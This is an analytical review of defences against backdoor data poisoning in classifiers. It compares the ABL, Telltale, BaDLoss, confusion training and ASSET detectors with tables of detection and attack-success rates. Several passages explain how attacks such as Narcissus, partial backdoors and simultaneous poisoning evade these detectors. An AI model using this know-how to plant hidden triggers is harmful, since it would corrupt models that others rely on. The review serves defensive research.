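*Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how ABL trains for about 20 epochs (passes through the training set) and marks the 1% of images with the lowest loss as poisoned. ABL then fine-tunes the model, lowering the loss on the other images as usual but raising it on the marked ones, so that the model unlearns the connection between trigger and label. This second stage can work even if ABL has marked only some of the poison, but someone who uses the first stage alone to clean a dataset has to find nearly all of it.

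Removing the images that ABL flags rarely stops an attack. In the 2023 tests by Pan and colleagues on CIFAR-10, ABL caught 93.4% of the Blended images, 28.1% of the WaNet images and none of the Narcissus images. It missed about 165 Blended images, and the model retrained on the remaining data had an attack success rate of 94.2%. In 2025, Alex and colleagues found ABL's unlearning stage unstable, so they deleted the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrained from scratch. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, run one at a time, the average success rate was 81.3%, compared with 79.2% without a defence.

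Gao and colleagues plotted the losses of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images throughout training, and their curves show why the assumption fails. With a universal backdoor triggered by a white square, the poisoned images always had the lower loss, which is the pattern ABL relies on. But with Narcissus they had the higher loss for all 400 epochs. Pan and colleagues also observe that Narcissus needs many epochs to take effect.

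When the attacker used the same white square for a partial backdoor, the losses of poisoned and clean images overlapped, and the poisoned images often had the higher loss. As in TaCT, the attacker had also added the square to images from other classes and kept their correct labels, so the model could no longer easily predict the label from the square alone.

Whether poisoned images have a higher or lower loss than clean ones may also depend on how the defender trains. Alex and colleagues, who used a different network and different training settings from Gao and colleagues, found that Narcissus images had a higher loss than clean ones only until epoch 10 and a lower loss afterwards. A detector that looks for low loss at a fixed epoch could therefore catch an attack in one set-up and miss it in another.

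### Clustering the end of the curve

Telltale makes no assumption about which loss is lower. It requires only that the curves of poisoned samples differ from those of clean ones in some consistent way, and it needs no trusted clean data. The procedure of Gao and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the suspect data and record the loss of every sample at every epoch.
2. Watch the loss on a validation set until it levels off, continue for a fixed number of epochs, and discard the part of each curve before that point. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, this left epochs 93 to 120.
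3. Compress each shortened curve with an LSTM autoencoder. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory along. The autoencoder has an encoder that turns the curve into a short vector and a decoder that learns to rebuild the curve from it. Telltale then keeps only the encoder.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves, and take the amplitude and phase of each wave.
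5. Cluster the results with DBSCAN, here set to look for at least four neighbours within a fixed radius.

The fourth step is the unusual one. The sequences (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) differ at every position, but they rise and fall at the same rate, and their Fourier transforms have identical amplitudes and differ only in phase. Comparing amplitudes therefore groups sequences that fluctuate alike, even if they are out of phase.

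The transform preserves all distances between points up to a constant factor, so any gain must come from using amplitude and phase as separate features. In visual comparisons, amplitude alone separated most of the poisoned samples, phase alone did worse, and the two together did best. Because Telltale applies the transform to the encoder's output, the frequencies need not correspond to how fast the loss fluctuates from epoch to epoch. The paper supports the method with experiments but has no theory of why poisoned samples should stand out in this form.

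The table gives the main results on CIFAR-10. The partial backdoor used a white square to make the model classify aeroplanes as cars, and another 2% of the dataset consisted of correctly labelled images with the same square.

| Attack | Poison ratio | ASR without a defence | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| Blended | 1% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.14% |
| WaNet | 5% | 91.3% | 97.3% | 0.22% |
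| ISSBA | 1% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 0.23% |
| Narcissus | 0.05% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.61% |
| Partial backdoor | 1% | 96.5% | 97.4% | 0.31% |

Telltale thus caught 24 of the 25 Narcissus images and nearly all of the partial-backdoor images, the two cases that defeat ABL. For BadNets, its true positive rate stayed between 98.3% and 99.5% across the tested poisoning rates of 0.5% to 5%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it caught 98.4% of BadNets images and 99.8% of Blended images. On the German traffic signs, whose classes range from 250 to 2,250 images, it caught 99.2% of partial-backdoor images.

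Gao and colleagues examined Telltale's errors. It missed 67 WaNet images. The backdoored model did not assign 40 of these to the target class, so the trigger had no visible effect on them, but the other 27 worked as the attacker intended. The paper doesn't report the attack's success rate on a model retrained on the cleaned data, but the missed images were probably too few to matter, since WaNet was not very successful even with 500 images. In the same test, Telltale wrongly flagged 104 clean images. Many of these were also unusual, as the model misclassified 61 of them.

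Telltale also did well on the adaptive blend attack, which had almost entirely evaded SPECTRE. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, it caught 95.3% of the poison, though its false positive rate was higher, at 1.97%. However, Qi and colleagues designed that attack to hide in the embeddings, not in the loss curves, so the result doesn't show how well Telltale would detect an attack designed to evade it.

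### What each step contributes

Gao and colleagues removed parts of Telltale and repeated the test on universal backdoors in CIFAR-10.

| Version | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method, BadNets | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| Whole curve instead of its end | 90.2% | 2.13% |
| No LSTM encoder | 85.2% | 35.3% |
| No Fourier transform | 83.3% | 40.1% |
| Neither encoder nor transform | 68.5% | 47.1% |

Without the Fourier transform, Telltale would flag nearly 20,000 of the 49,500 clean images, which would make it useless for cleaning a dataset. Cutting off the early part of the curve mattered more for Narcissus than for BadNets. On Narcissus, using the whole curve reduced the number of poisoned images caught from 24 to 21 and raised the false positive rate from 0.61% to 4.34%.

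The choice of clustering algorithm matters most when the dataset is clean. K-means with two clusters caught 97.1% of the poison in a poisoned dataset, but it also flagged 51.0% of a clean one. Hierarchical clustering, which Gao and colleagues also set to two clusters, caught all the poison and flagged 42.8% of the clean dataset. DBSCAN can return a single cluster, but Telltale, which uses it, still flagged 1.24% of a clean CIFAR-10, about 620 images. This result and the one for the adaptive blend are both above the 0.61% that the paper's abstract gives as the upper limit for all its experiments.

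Telltale did best on Narcissus, partial backdoors and clean data in a comparison with ASSET and confusion training, another detector from 2023, but Telltale's own developers ran the comparison.

### Sound, text and a person's age

A model that predicts a number has no classes for a detector to search, but a detector can still use its loss. Gao and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from 4,113 photographs of faces, after adding a white square to 1% of them and changing their age labels to 50. Telltale found all of the roughly 41 poisoned photographs and wrongly flagged 0.04% of the others, or one or two images. Gao and colleagues describe it as the only training-data detector they know of that applies to tasks other than classification.

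They also tested it on recorded speech and on text, with a different kind of trigger each time.

| Data | Trigger | Poison ratio | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech commands | a cough | 3% | 97.3% | 0.13% |
| Spoken digits | a burst of random noise | 1% | 94.7% | 0.27% |
| Film reviews | a misspelled last word | 3% | 99.4% | 0.17% |
| Questions sorted by topic | "Do" added at the front | 1% | 95.4% | 0.38% |

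The lower rates on spoken digits and on questions fall just short of the abstract's other limit, a true positive rate of at least 95.52%. The set of questions is small, with about 55 poisoned samples among 5,500, so each miss lowers the true positive rate there by nearly two percentage points. These tests show that the method does not depend on anything specific to images, but the text classifiers were small networks trained over dozens of epochs, so the tests don't show how it would work for large language models. A model trained on most of its data only once would have no curve to analyse for those samples.

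### Several attackers at once

Each of these tests put only one attack in the data. A dataset collected from the web could contain poison from several independent attackers, or from one attacker who plants several backdoors in the hope that one survives. Alex and colleagues tested seven attacks together on CIFAR-10: a small checkerboard patch, a single pixel, two faint overlays, a frequency pattern, Narcissus, and another clean-label attack that adds sinusoidal stripes. Each attack was at full strength, and no image carried more than one trigger. Poisoned images made up about 8% of the dataset.

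The model learned most of the backdoors well, with an average attack success rate of 81.1%, and clean accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. An attack can also be more effective when combined with others. On the German traffic signs, the single-pixel attack succeeded 1.0% of the time by itself and 93.1% of the time alongside the others.

Several simultaneous attacks can mislead detectors designed for a single attack. Activation Clustering splits a class into two groups, but a class targeted by two attackers contains at least three. Spectral Signatures computes its score along a single direction, but different triggers may shift the embeddings in different directions. Neural Cleanse looks for classes that stand out from the rest, and none do if most classes are targets.

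Alex and colleagues suggest two reasons why ABL fails: some attacks do not have a low loss at the epoch it examines, and one very easy attack may take up all the lowest places, so ABL misses the others. The second reason cannot fully explain the results on CIFAR-10. ABL deleted 15% of the dataset, or 7,500 images. This was nearly twice the number of poisoned images, so there was room for all of them. Many poisoned images must have had higher losses than thousands of clean images. ABL reduced the success rate of Narcissus to 5.0% and of the frequency attack to 14.9%, but the other five attacks remained above 60%.

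The next table compares average attack success rates after each defence, first with the attacks run separately and then with all of them together. The last row is for BaDLoss, the detector Alex and colleagues propose.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, separate | CIFAR-10, together | Traffic signs, separate | Traffic signs, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6% | 81.1% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
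| Activation Clustering | 66.3% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 88.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | 21.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 80.8% |
| ABL | 81.3% | 63.9% | 45.5% | 86.2% |
| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 8.0% | 32.7% | 10.3% |

Neural Cleanse gives the clearest sign that combining attacks defeats a defence. On traffic signs, it stopped most attacks separately but none together. Combining attacks explains less in other cases. ABL did better on CIFAR-10 against all the attacks together than against each one separately, and Activation Clustering was already failing against single attacks.

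### Distance from trusted curves

BaDLoss starts from the same observation as Telltale, that some poisoned images have an unusually low loss and others an unusually high one, but it uses trusted images to define what is usual. Alex and colleagues include 250 images they know to be clean in the training set. They train for 30% of the normal number of epochs, which is 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, and record the loss of every image after each one. The sequence of losses for an image is a vector s. Its score is

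Σ ln(‖s − g‖ + ε),

where the sum runs over the 50 nearest curves g of trusted images and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm defined. They delete the 40% of images with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

A made-up example with three epochs shows why it helps to compare whole loss curves. Suppose a trusted image has losses (2.0, 1.0, 0.5). A poisoned image that the model learns quickly might have (1.0, 0.2, 0.1), and one that it learns late might have (2.6, 1.0, 0.1). At the second epoch the late learner has the same loss as the trusted image, so a detector that checked only that epoch would miss it. The Euclidean distance from the trusted curve is 1.34 for the quick learner, 0.72 for the late learner, and 0.14 for another clean image with losses (1.9, 1.1, 0.5).

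Storing the curves for the 1.2 million images of ImageNet-1k over 15 epochs takes only 18 million numbers, or 72 megabytes. Noise is a bigger problem, because training on several attacks at once causes sudden jumps in the loss. BaDLoss therefore ignores any epoch whose average loss is more than twice the recent average.

With all seven attacks in CIFAR-10, BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate to 7.98%. The average over the eight other defences was 63.44%, but their results varied widely. Causal Backdoor Defense, which trains one model to learn backdoors and a second to avoid what the first has learned, reduced the rate to 15.1%, but its clean accuracy was only 70.8%. BaDLoss kept clean accuracy at 88.4%, compared with 91.8% without a defence. The 7.98% figure for BaDLoss is uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper the average for the same setting is 11.35%, with one of the overlay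 attacks succeeding 29.7% of the time instead of 6.2%.

To get these results, BaDLoss deletes 40% of CIFAR-10, or 20,000 images. Only about 4,000 images in the dataset are poisoned, so at least 16,000 of the deleted ones are clean, and the false positive rate would be about 35% even if BaDLoss caught all the poison. Much of its advantage over Spectral Signatures on this dataset comes from deleting more data. Spectral Signatures removed only 15% and left an average attack success rate of 46.4%. When Alex and colleagues had BaDLoss delete 20%, the average was 60.2%, and at 10% it was 82.2%, no better than with no defence.

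The traffic-sign results are stronger evidence for the score itself. Deleting 10% lowered the average from 89.2% to 48.2%, well below the 80.8% for Spectral Signatures, which deleted 15%. However, BaDLoss removed 52.5% of the clean images in the smallest classes, where a model has few examples to learn from and the loss fluctuates more, compared with 25.5% in the largest.

On ImageNet-1k, with five attacks and a total poison ratio of 0.28%, BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate from 88.57% to 15.61%, and clean accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.5%. The success rates of three attacks dropped below 3%, but sinusoidal stripes still succeeded 46.0% of the time. BaDLoss did worst on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 9,500 training images. The average success rate there was 19.2%, but the patch succeeded 35.6% of the time and the stripes 53.2%. Alex and colleagues think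 loss curves are noisier in small datasets.

BaDLoss relies on the first 30% of training, which Telltale discards. The two findings are compatible because the early losses of clean images may vary too much for clustering but still be informative to a defender who has trusted curves to compare them with. Neither paper tests the other's detector, and Gao and colleagues did not test Telltale on several attacks at once. DBSCAN could in principle put each attack in its own cluster, but the sudden jumps in loss that cause problems for BaDLoss would also affect the curves Telltale compresses.

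## Detectors that train a model to separate clean from poisoned samples

With the detectors described so far, the defender trains a model on the poisoned data and then searches the backdoored model for traces of the attack. How clear those traces are depends largely on the attacker, and some attackers design their poison to leave very few.

In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), many of whom also devised the adaptive blend and adaptive patch attacks, argue that this approach fails to use the defender's main advantage. Attackers can do nothing more once they have handed over the data, but the defender can still choose how to train on it. The detection model need not even be accurate, because the defender discards it afterwards. The defender can therefore choose a training procedure solely for how differently it makes clean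 and poisoned samples behave.

They also state the argument formally. A passive detector uses the ordinary training procedure and looks for the decision rule with the highest true positive rate, subject to a limit on the false positive rate. An active detector chooses both the training procedure and the rule. Its best result can't be worse, because it can still choose ordinary training. But this holds whenever someone gains an extra choice, and it doesn't help the defender choose a training procedure.

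The two standard procedures are confusion training, from Qi and colleagues, and ASSET, from Pan and colleagues. Both use a base set of trusted clean images. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) treats them as variants of one approach because both optimise in opposite directions on the base set and the suspect data.

### Confusion training

Confusion training tries to stop a model from learning the real classes, so that the trigger is the only thing left that predicts a label. The basic procedure is as follows:

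1. Train an ordinary model on the suspect data.
2. Draw a batch of suspect images with the labels they came with, and a batch of base-set images, giving each of the latter a random wrong label.
3. Take one training step to reduce (ℓₛ + (λ − 1)ℓ_c) / λ, where ℓₛ is the average loss on the suspect batch and ℓ_c is the average loss on the mislabelled batch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of 6,000 times, drawing new random labels each time.
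5. Flag every suspect image whose label matches the model's prediction.

Here, a match between the model's prediction and an image's label is a reason to delete the image, even though a match is normally a sign that the label is right.

Qi and colleagues set λ to 20, so the mislabelled batch has 95% of the weight. In a simplified case with ten equally common classes, a clean bird in the suspect batch is labelled "bird", and a bird in the mislabelled batch has one of the nine other labels. The model can't tell which batch a bird came from, so it minimizes its loss by predicting 5% for "bird" and about 10.6% for each other class, which makes the correct label the least likely. But a stop sign with a yellow sticker appears only in the suspect batch, always labelled "speed limit". No image in the mislabelled batch contradicts the link between sticker and label, so the model can keep it.

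An image's random label must never be its true label. Otherwise, the same calculation would give "bird" 14.5% and every other class 9.5%, and the model would still recognise birds. The random labels must also change at every step. If they were fixed, a network would eventually memorise both batches image by image. Its predictions would then match every label in the suspect data, and the detector would flag the whole dataset.

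The calculation can't fully explain why the method works. It assumes the model is trained until its loss stops falling, and it implies that with more than 20 classes the model would still rank the correct label highest. Yet Qi and colleagues also had good results on German traffic signs, which have 43 classes. In practice, the model's predictions never settle because the labels of the base-set images keep changing.

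### Six rounds of distillation

After one round of confusion training, the poisoned images have low losses, but so do some clean images. Qi and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure. After each round, they rank the whole dataset by loss, keep a fixed share with the lowest losses, and train the next model on only those images. Each round removes more clean images and raises the concentration of poison, which they compare to distilling a liquid.

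In the main CIFAR-10 test with BadNets, 150 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. The table shows how the share of poisoned images would rise if each selection kept every poisoned image.

| Round | Images in the training set | Share that is poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 6 | 500 | 30% |

By the last round, the backdoor is a large part of what the model has to learn, and few clean images are left for it to learn the real classes from. The model from that round then makes a prediction for each of the original 50,000 images. The defender fixes the size of every selection beforehand, without knowing how much of the data is poisoned. Pan and colleagues suspect that such fixed settings make the method fail when the poison ratio is very high.

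In a last step, the detector limits false alarms by flagging images only in likely target classes. To find these classes, it splits each class into images whose labels match the prediction and images whose labels don't. It reduces their embeddings to two dimensions, then fits one Gaussian to each group and another to the whole class. If the two Gaussians together make a typical image more than twice as likely as the single Gaussian does, the class counts as a possible target. This step resembles SCAn, except that the embeddings come from a model that the defender has trained to pull the groups apart.

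The restriction to target classes makes some of the false positive rates hard to interpret. Each ImageNet-1k class contains only about 0.1% of the images, so a detector that deleted the entire target class would have a false positive rate of about 0.1%, and the overall accuracy of the retrained model would hardly change. Qi and colleagues report about the same rate on ImageNet-1k. This is lower than their rates on smaller datasets, and they suggest that clean images are harder to memorise when there are more of them and the task is more complicated.

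Confusion training also depends on the choice of network. It was stable with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121. Qi and colleagues attribute the failures to these two networks being harder to train, since VGG16 lacks the shortcut connections that help signals pass through many layers, and DenseNet121 is very deep.

### Where the labels come in

Confusion training needs labels for the suspect data, because steps 1 and 3 train on those labels and step 5 compares them with the model's predictions. It therefore can't detect poisoned samples among unlabelled images collected for self-supervised learning.

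The base set can be unlabelled, though. The detector needs an image's true class only to avoid choosing that class when it assigns a random label, and the ordinary model from step 1 can predict the true class because a backdoored model is still accurate on clean images. The implementation of confusion training uses the model's own predictions as labels, and 2,000 images is only the default size of the base set, so Pan and colleagues overstate the method's requirements when they describe it as needing at least 2,000 labelled clean images.

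The method doesn't rely on its inputs being images. It also worked on a set of 600,000 program files, each described by 2,351 numbers, that had been poisoned to make malware look harmless.

### A trigger made of the target class's own features

Confusion training assumes that a model can still learn the trigger after it can no longer tell the real classes apart. Qi and colleagues prove that the method works in a simple case where this assumption holds, a linear model with two classes. One class has its signal in the first k coordinates of the input, the other has its signal in the next k, and the trigger is in a third group of k coordinates that neither class uses. If training stops at the right time, the detector finds nearly all the poisoned samples and flags hardly any clean ones. The proof gives no guarantee for deep networks.

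Suppose a model describes each image by three numbers, which measure the features of class A, the features of class B and the trigger, a sticker. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and predicts B if the sum is positive and A if it is negative. Ordinary training might produce the weights (−2, 2, 4). Confusion training might change them to (1, −1, 4), reversing the signs of the first two but leaving the third alone because no image in the base set has a sticker. This suggests that an attacker could defeat confusion training by putting the trigger in coordinates that the target class already uses.

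| Training image | Features | Label | Ordinary model | After confusion training | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean A | (1, 0, 0) | A | −2, so A | 1, so B | no |
| clean B | (0, 1, 0) | B | 2, so B | −1, so A | no |
| A with a sticker | (1, 0, 1) | B | 2, so B | 5, so B | yes |
| B with extra B features | (0, 2, 0) | B | 4, so B | −2, so A | no |

The last row represents Narcissus, whose trigger is strong evidence for the target class. When confusion training removes the model's ability to recognize class B, it also removes its ability to recognize the trigger, so the detector cannot distinguish the poisoned image from a clean one.

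Qi and colleagues did not test confusion training on Narcissus. Pan and colleagues did in 2023, and it found none of the 25 poisoned images. In the same study, the method missed only one of 25 BadNets images and two of 25 Blended images, so the small number of poisoned images doesn't explain the failure by itself. Clean labels don't explain it by themselves either, because the method found every image of the Label Consistent attack, which also uses clean labels but has an arbitrary pattern as its trigger.

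Gao and colleagues also found in 2025 that confusion training fails against Narcissus. *RPP* (2026), which deals with datasets whose classes differ in size, reports that confusion training caught 22.1% of the Narcissus samples in one setting and none in another. The method may also fail against other attacks. In *SCR* (2026), it had the highest average true positive rate of the older detectors on Tiny ImageNet, but it missed every sample of an attack called BAAT.

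### ASSET's opposing losses

ASSET, short for Active Separation via Offset, also trains a network on the base set and the suspect data together, but instead of using random labels, it lowers a loss on the base set and raises a loss on the suspect data. A clean image of a bird in the suspect data looks like the birds in the base set, so the two effects roughly cancel out. A poisoned image looks like nothing in the base set, so its loss only goes up. Poisoned images therefore end up with high losses, not low ones as in confusion training.

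If B is the base set, D the suspect dataset and f(x; θ) the output of a network with weights θ, ASSET looks for the θ that minimises

(1/|B|) Σ L₁(f(x; θ)) − (1/|D|) Σ L₂(f(x; θ)),

where the first sum runs over B and the second over D. Pan and colleagues found that pursuing both goals in a single step made training unstable, so they alternate. The network takes one step that lowers L₁ on a small batch from the base set, then one that raises L₂ on a small batch from the suspect data, and so on. In their experiments this was stable, but they have no theory of why, or of when it converges.

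For L₁ they use the variance of the logits, the raw scores that a network gives to each class before it converts them into probabilities. With k classes, logits f₁, …, fₖ and average logit f̄, the loss is

L_var = (1/k) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)².

If ten logits are all equal, the network rates every class as equally likely and the loss is 0. If one logit is 10 and the other nine are 0, the average is 1 and the loss is (9² + 9 × 1²) / 10 = 9. Lowering this loss on the base set trains the network to produce similar logits for all classes on clean images, while raising it on the suspect data trains the network to produce widely spread logits on the images there that aren't clean.

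The formula contains no labels, so ASSET can also use the same variance for L₂ when the suspect data is unlabeled. When the data has labels, Pan and colleagues use the ordinary classification loss, −ln p, for L₂ because it separates the two groups faster. They keep the variance for L₁ even if they know the base set's labels, because it falls more steadily. A small random batch may contain many images of one class and none of another, which makes the classification loss fluctuate, whereas the variance treats all classes alike.

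They also offer a theoretical reason for optimism. Under Le Cam's bound, a result from statistics, the lowest average error any detector can achieve in telling two distributions apart is (1 − V)/2, where V is the total variation distance between them. V is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same image. If clean data never contains the trigger, V is 1 and a perfect detector exists.

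Even if a model that separates clean from poisoned samples exists, ASSET may not find it. Some triggers also occur in clean data, so a model that sees only the images may be unable to separate the two. For example, Chen, Liu and colleagues used reading glasses as a trigger, but any large collection of faces includes people who wear them. In such cases, a detector can succeed only by considering the image together with its label.

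### Why one loop is not enough

These alternating steps form a single loop, which fails in two situations. One is when poisoned images are rare, because raising a batch's average loss then mostly raises the loss of clean images. At a poison ratio of 5%, a batch of 128 images contains about six poisoned ones. At 0.05%, the ratio in the Narcissus attack, about fifteen out of sixteen batches contain none.

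The other case is when the backdoor takes many epochs to learn. The network has to train long enough to pick up the trigger, but a large network trained that long can also memorise individual images. Its loss is then low on every image in the base set and high on every image in the suspect data, whether clean or poisoned. The losses for clean images no longer cancel out, because they depend on which set each image came from.

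Pan and colleagues consider a defender who could raise the loss on poisoned images only. Rare poison would no longer be a problem, since every image in the second step would be poisoned. Memorisation would be harmless too, because the network would memorise only images that ought to have a high loss. The defender would need to know already which images are poisoned, but an approximation may be good enough, because the second step needs only a batch of mostly poisoned images, even if it leaves out some of the poison.

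### Concentrating the poison

Each time the outer loop draws a batch of suspect images, an inner loop trains a second, much smaller network to pick out the most suspicious ones. The outer loop then raises the loss on only those images.

The small network has two layers with 128 hidden neurons. Its input is the output of an ordinary model that the defender has already trained on the suspect data. This division of labour is deliberate. The ordinary model has learned complex features, including the trigger, while the small network has too little capacity to memorise images. For each image it produces a number m between 0 and 1, and it learns by reducing

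−(average of ln(1 − m) over a base-set batch) − (average of ln m over the suspect batch).

The first term pushes m towards 0 for base-set images, and the second pushes it towards 1 for suspect ones. Clean images are in both batches, so their values of m end up in between.

Suppose 5% of the suspect batch is poisoned, and the ordinary model's outputs have the same distribution for all clean images but a very different one for poisoned images. A type of clean image that makes up a share s of the base-set batch then makes up 0.95s of the suspect batch, and the loss is lowest when m is 0.95 / 1.95, or about 0.49. For poisoned images, which appear only in the suspect batch, the best value of m is 1. The gap between these values is smaller in real data because the ordinary model's outputs separate the groups imperfectly. ASSET shares this weakness with the passive detectors, but here it only needs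 to find some of the poison in each batch.

The loop then needs a rule for how many images to select. Pan and colleagues select those whose value of m has an adjusted outlyingness of at least 2. This measure from robust statistics is how far a value lies from the median, relative to the spread of the data and with an allowance for skewed distributions. The cut-off score is the same for every batch, but the corresponding value of m changes. Selecting a fixed number of images wouldn't work because the amount of poison varies between batches by chance, and a fixed value of m wouldn't work because the distribution of m shifts with the amount of poison.

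When a batch contains no poison, the inner loop selects only clean samples, and the outer loop needlessly raises their loss. This may be related to Gao and colleagues' finding that ASSET wrongly flags a large share of a dataset that contains no poison.

### Where to draw the line

When training ends, ASSET computes L₂ for every suspect image. It uses only these final values, whereas Telltale and BaDLoss use whole loss curves. If L₂ is the variance, its value for clean images should be near 0. If L₂ is the classification loss and there are ten classes, the value should be near 2.3, the loss of a model that gives every class equal probability.

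Fitting a mixture of two Gaussians, one for clean images and one for poisoned ones, is an unreliable way to find the boundary when poison is rare. The mixture fits better if both Gaussians cover clean images and neither covers the poison, much as k-means divides a clean class in half.

Pan and colleagues therefore fit a single Gaussian to the losses of clean images. They assume that the attacker has poisoned at most half the dataset, so they set aside the half with the highest losses, which should include all the poison. They fit the Gaussian to the other half and flag every image in the whole dataset whose loss has a density below one in a million. Unlike Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, this method doesn't require the defender to estimate the poison ratio.

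This threshold is on the density of the fitted Gaussian, not on a probability, so it doesn't mean that the rule flags one clean image in a million. The density falls to 0.000001 about 5.1 standard deviations from the mean if the standard deviation is 1, and about 5.5 if it is 0.1. Almost no sample from that Gaussian would lie so far out, and Pan and colleagues expect the rule to keep more than 99.99% of clean images.

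The measured false positive rates are higher than this implies, for example 0.34% on Narcissus. The fit may be part of the reason, because the lower half of a bell curve has a lower mean and a smaller spread than the whole curve. If the losses of clean images followed a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, a fit to the lower half would put the cutoff only about 2.6 true standard deviations above the true mean, and ASSET would flag roughly 0.5% of clean images. Real losses may not be Gaussian, but this estimate is close to several of the measured rates.

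### Testing the inner loop

Pan and colleagues removed the inner loop and ran the detector on CIFAR-10 with two amounts of BadNets poison.

| Version | Poison ratio | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer loop only | 5% | 39.0% | 37.3% |
| Both loops | 5% | 99.5% | 5.24% |
| Outer loop only | 20% | 96.6% | 0.83% |
| Both loops | 20% | 99.9% | 0.03% |

When 20% of the images were poisoned, the outer loop did well without help. At 5%, it was barely better than picking images at random, because it flagged clean images at almost the same rate as poisoned ones. It found 975 of the 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 17,700 clean ones.

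The table's false positive rate for both loops at 5% poison is doubtful. It is 5.24%, but the paper's main results give 0.55% for the same attack and poison ratio, with the same true positive rate. A rate of 5.24% would mean that about 2,490 clean images were flagged, making up half of all flagged images, while 0.55% would mean about 260, or about one in ten. Both rates are far below the 37.3% of the outer loop alone.

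The experiment supports only one of the two reasons for adding the inner loop. It shows that the outer loop is not enough on its own when there is less poison, but it used BadNets, which models learn quickly, and the paper has no matching test on an attack that models learn slowly, such as Narcissus. The complete method did find 23 of the 25 Narcissus images in 2023. In a newer comparison in *RPP*, ASSET caught 92.1% of the Narcissus samples in one setting but only 2.0% in another.

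### What the extra training costs

Active detectors need more training than passive detectors, which need one ordinary training run and a short analysis. Pan and colleagues timed eight detectors on CIFAR-10 using one graphics card, on which an ordinary training run took 30 minutes. The totals below include that run for detectors that need it.

| Detector | Total time in minutes |
|---|---|
| ABL | 14 |
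| Spectral Signatures | 31 |
| Activation Clustering | 32 |
| SPECTRE | 32 |
| STRIP | 36 |
| Beatrix | 43 |
| ASSET | 60 |
| Confusion training | 105 |

ASSET takes twice as long as an ordinary training run because it trains its own network after the ordinary model. A defender who has already trained a model on the data needs only the 30 minutes it takes to train ASSET's network. Confusion training takes three and a half times as long as an ordinary run in these measurements.

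Qi and colleagues give a lower estimate of the computation their own method needs. Each of the six rounds begins with an ordinary training run on a smaller dataset than the last, and the dataset sizes add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/50 + 1/100 = 1.77 times the original. Including the steps on mislabelled batches, they estimate that the method needs about twice the computation of one run, and their timings agree. Confusion training took 150 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 93 on the German traffic signs, while Spectral Signatures took 77 and 41. These times exclude training a final model on the cleaned data.

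The extra computation is harder to justify when the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model, since a main attraction of fine-tuning is avoiding long training. *Secure Transfer Learning* objects that ASSET still requires training an additional full network in this case. The extra computation is easier to justify when the final model is large and starts from random weights, because the defender can clean the data with a much smaller model. Qi and colleagues cleaned ImageNet-1k with ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, and then used the cleaned data to train a vision transformer that was, by their count, more than ten times as large.

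## Why detection rates change with the attack and the share of poison

A detector that catches nearly every poisoned image in one test may catch none in another. The tests usually differ in both the attack and the amount of poison, because researchers tend to use as much poison as each attack's inventors did. Pan and colleagues did the same in their 2023 comparison, but they also repeated two of the attacks at five poison ratios, which partly separates the effect of the attack from the effect of the amount of poison.

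### Eight detectors and seven attacks

For each attack, Pan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and ran ASSET and seven earlier detectors on the poisoned data. SPECTRE, Beatrix, STRIP and confusion training used the same 1,000 trusted images as ASSET. The table shows the share of poisoned images each detector caught. The last column is the average of the other seven columns.

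| Detector | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | ISSBA | Label Consistent | Sleeper Agent | Narcissus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 95.6% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 0% | 80.2% | 87.6% | 0% | 52.0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.9% | 99.8% | 1.0% | 80.2% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Beatrix | 93.8% | 67.9% | 82.2% | 73.4% | 91.2% | 69.8% | 12.0% | 70.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 90.5% | 65.4% | 8.3% | 11.0% | 91.2% | 75.6% | 0% | 48.9% |
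| ABL | 85.4% | 93.4% | 28.1% | 55.2% | 87.2% | 73.4% | 0% | 60.4% |
| STRIP | 25.4% | 17.3% | 5.1% | 68.8% | 100% | 63.4% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Confusion training | 99.0% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 95.2% | 0% | 83.5% |
| ASSET | 99.5% | 100% | 90.7% | 95.6% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 92.0% | 95.8% |

Every earlier detector did well on at least one attack, but all of them failed on Narcissus. Beatrix found three of the 25 Narcissus images and the other six found none. ASSET's worst result was 90.7%, on WaNet.

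The next table shows the results of deleting the flagged images and retraining. Without a defence, the attack success rate averaged 94.3%. Pan and colleagues count an attack as stopped if its success rate falls below 20%.

| Detector | Average FPR | Average ASR | Highest ASR | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 3.6% | 52.1% | 99.7% | 3 of 7 |
| SPECTRE | 3.1% | 50.9% | 100% | 3 of 7 |
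| Beatrix | 1.5% | 39.0% | 94.9% | 4 of 7 |
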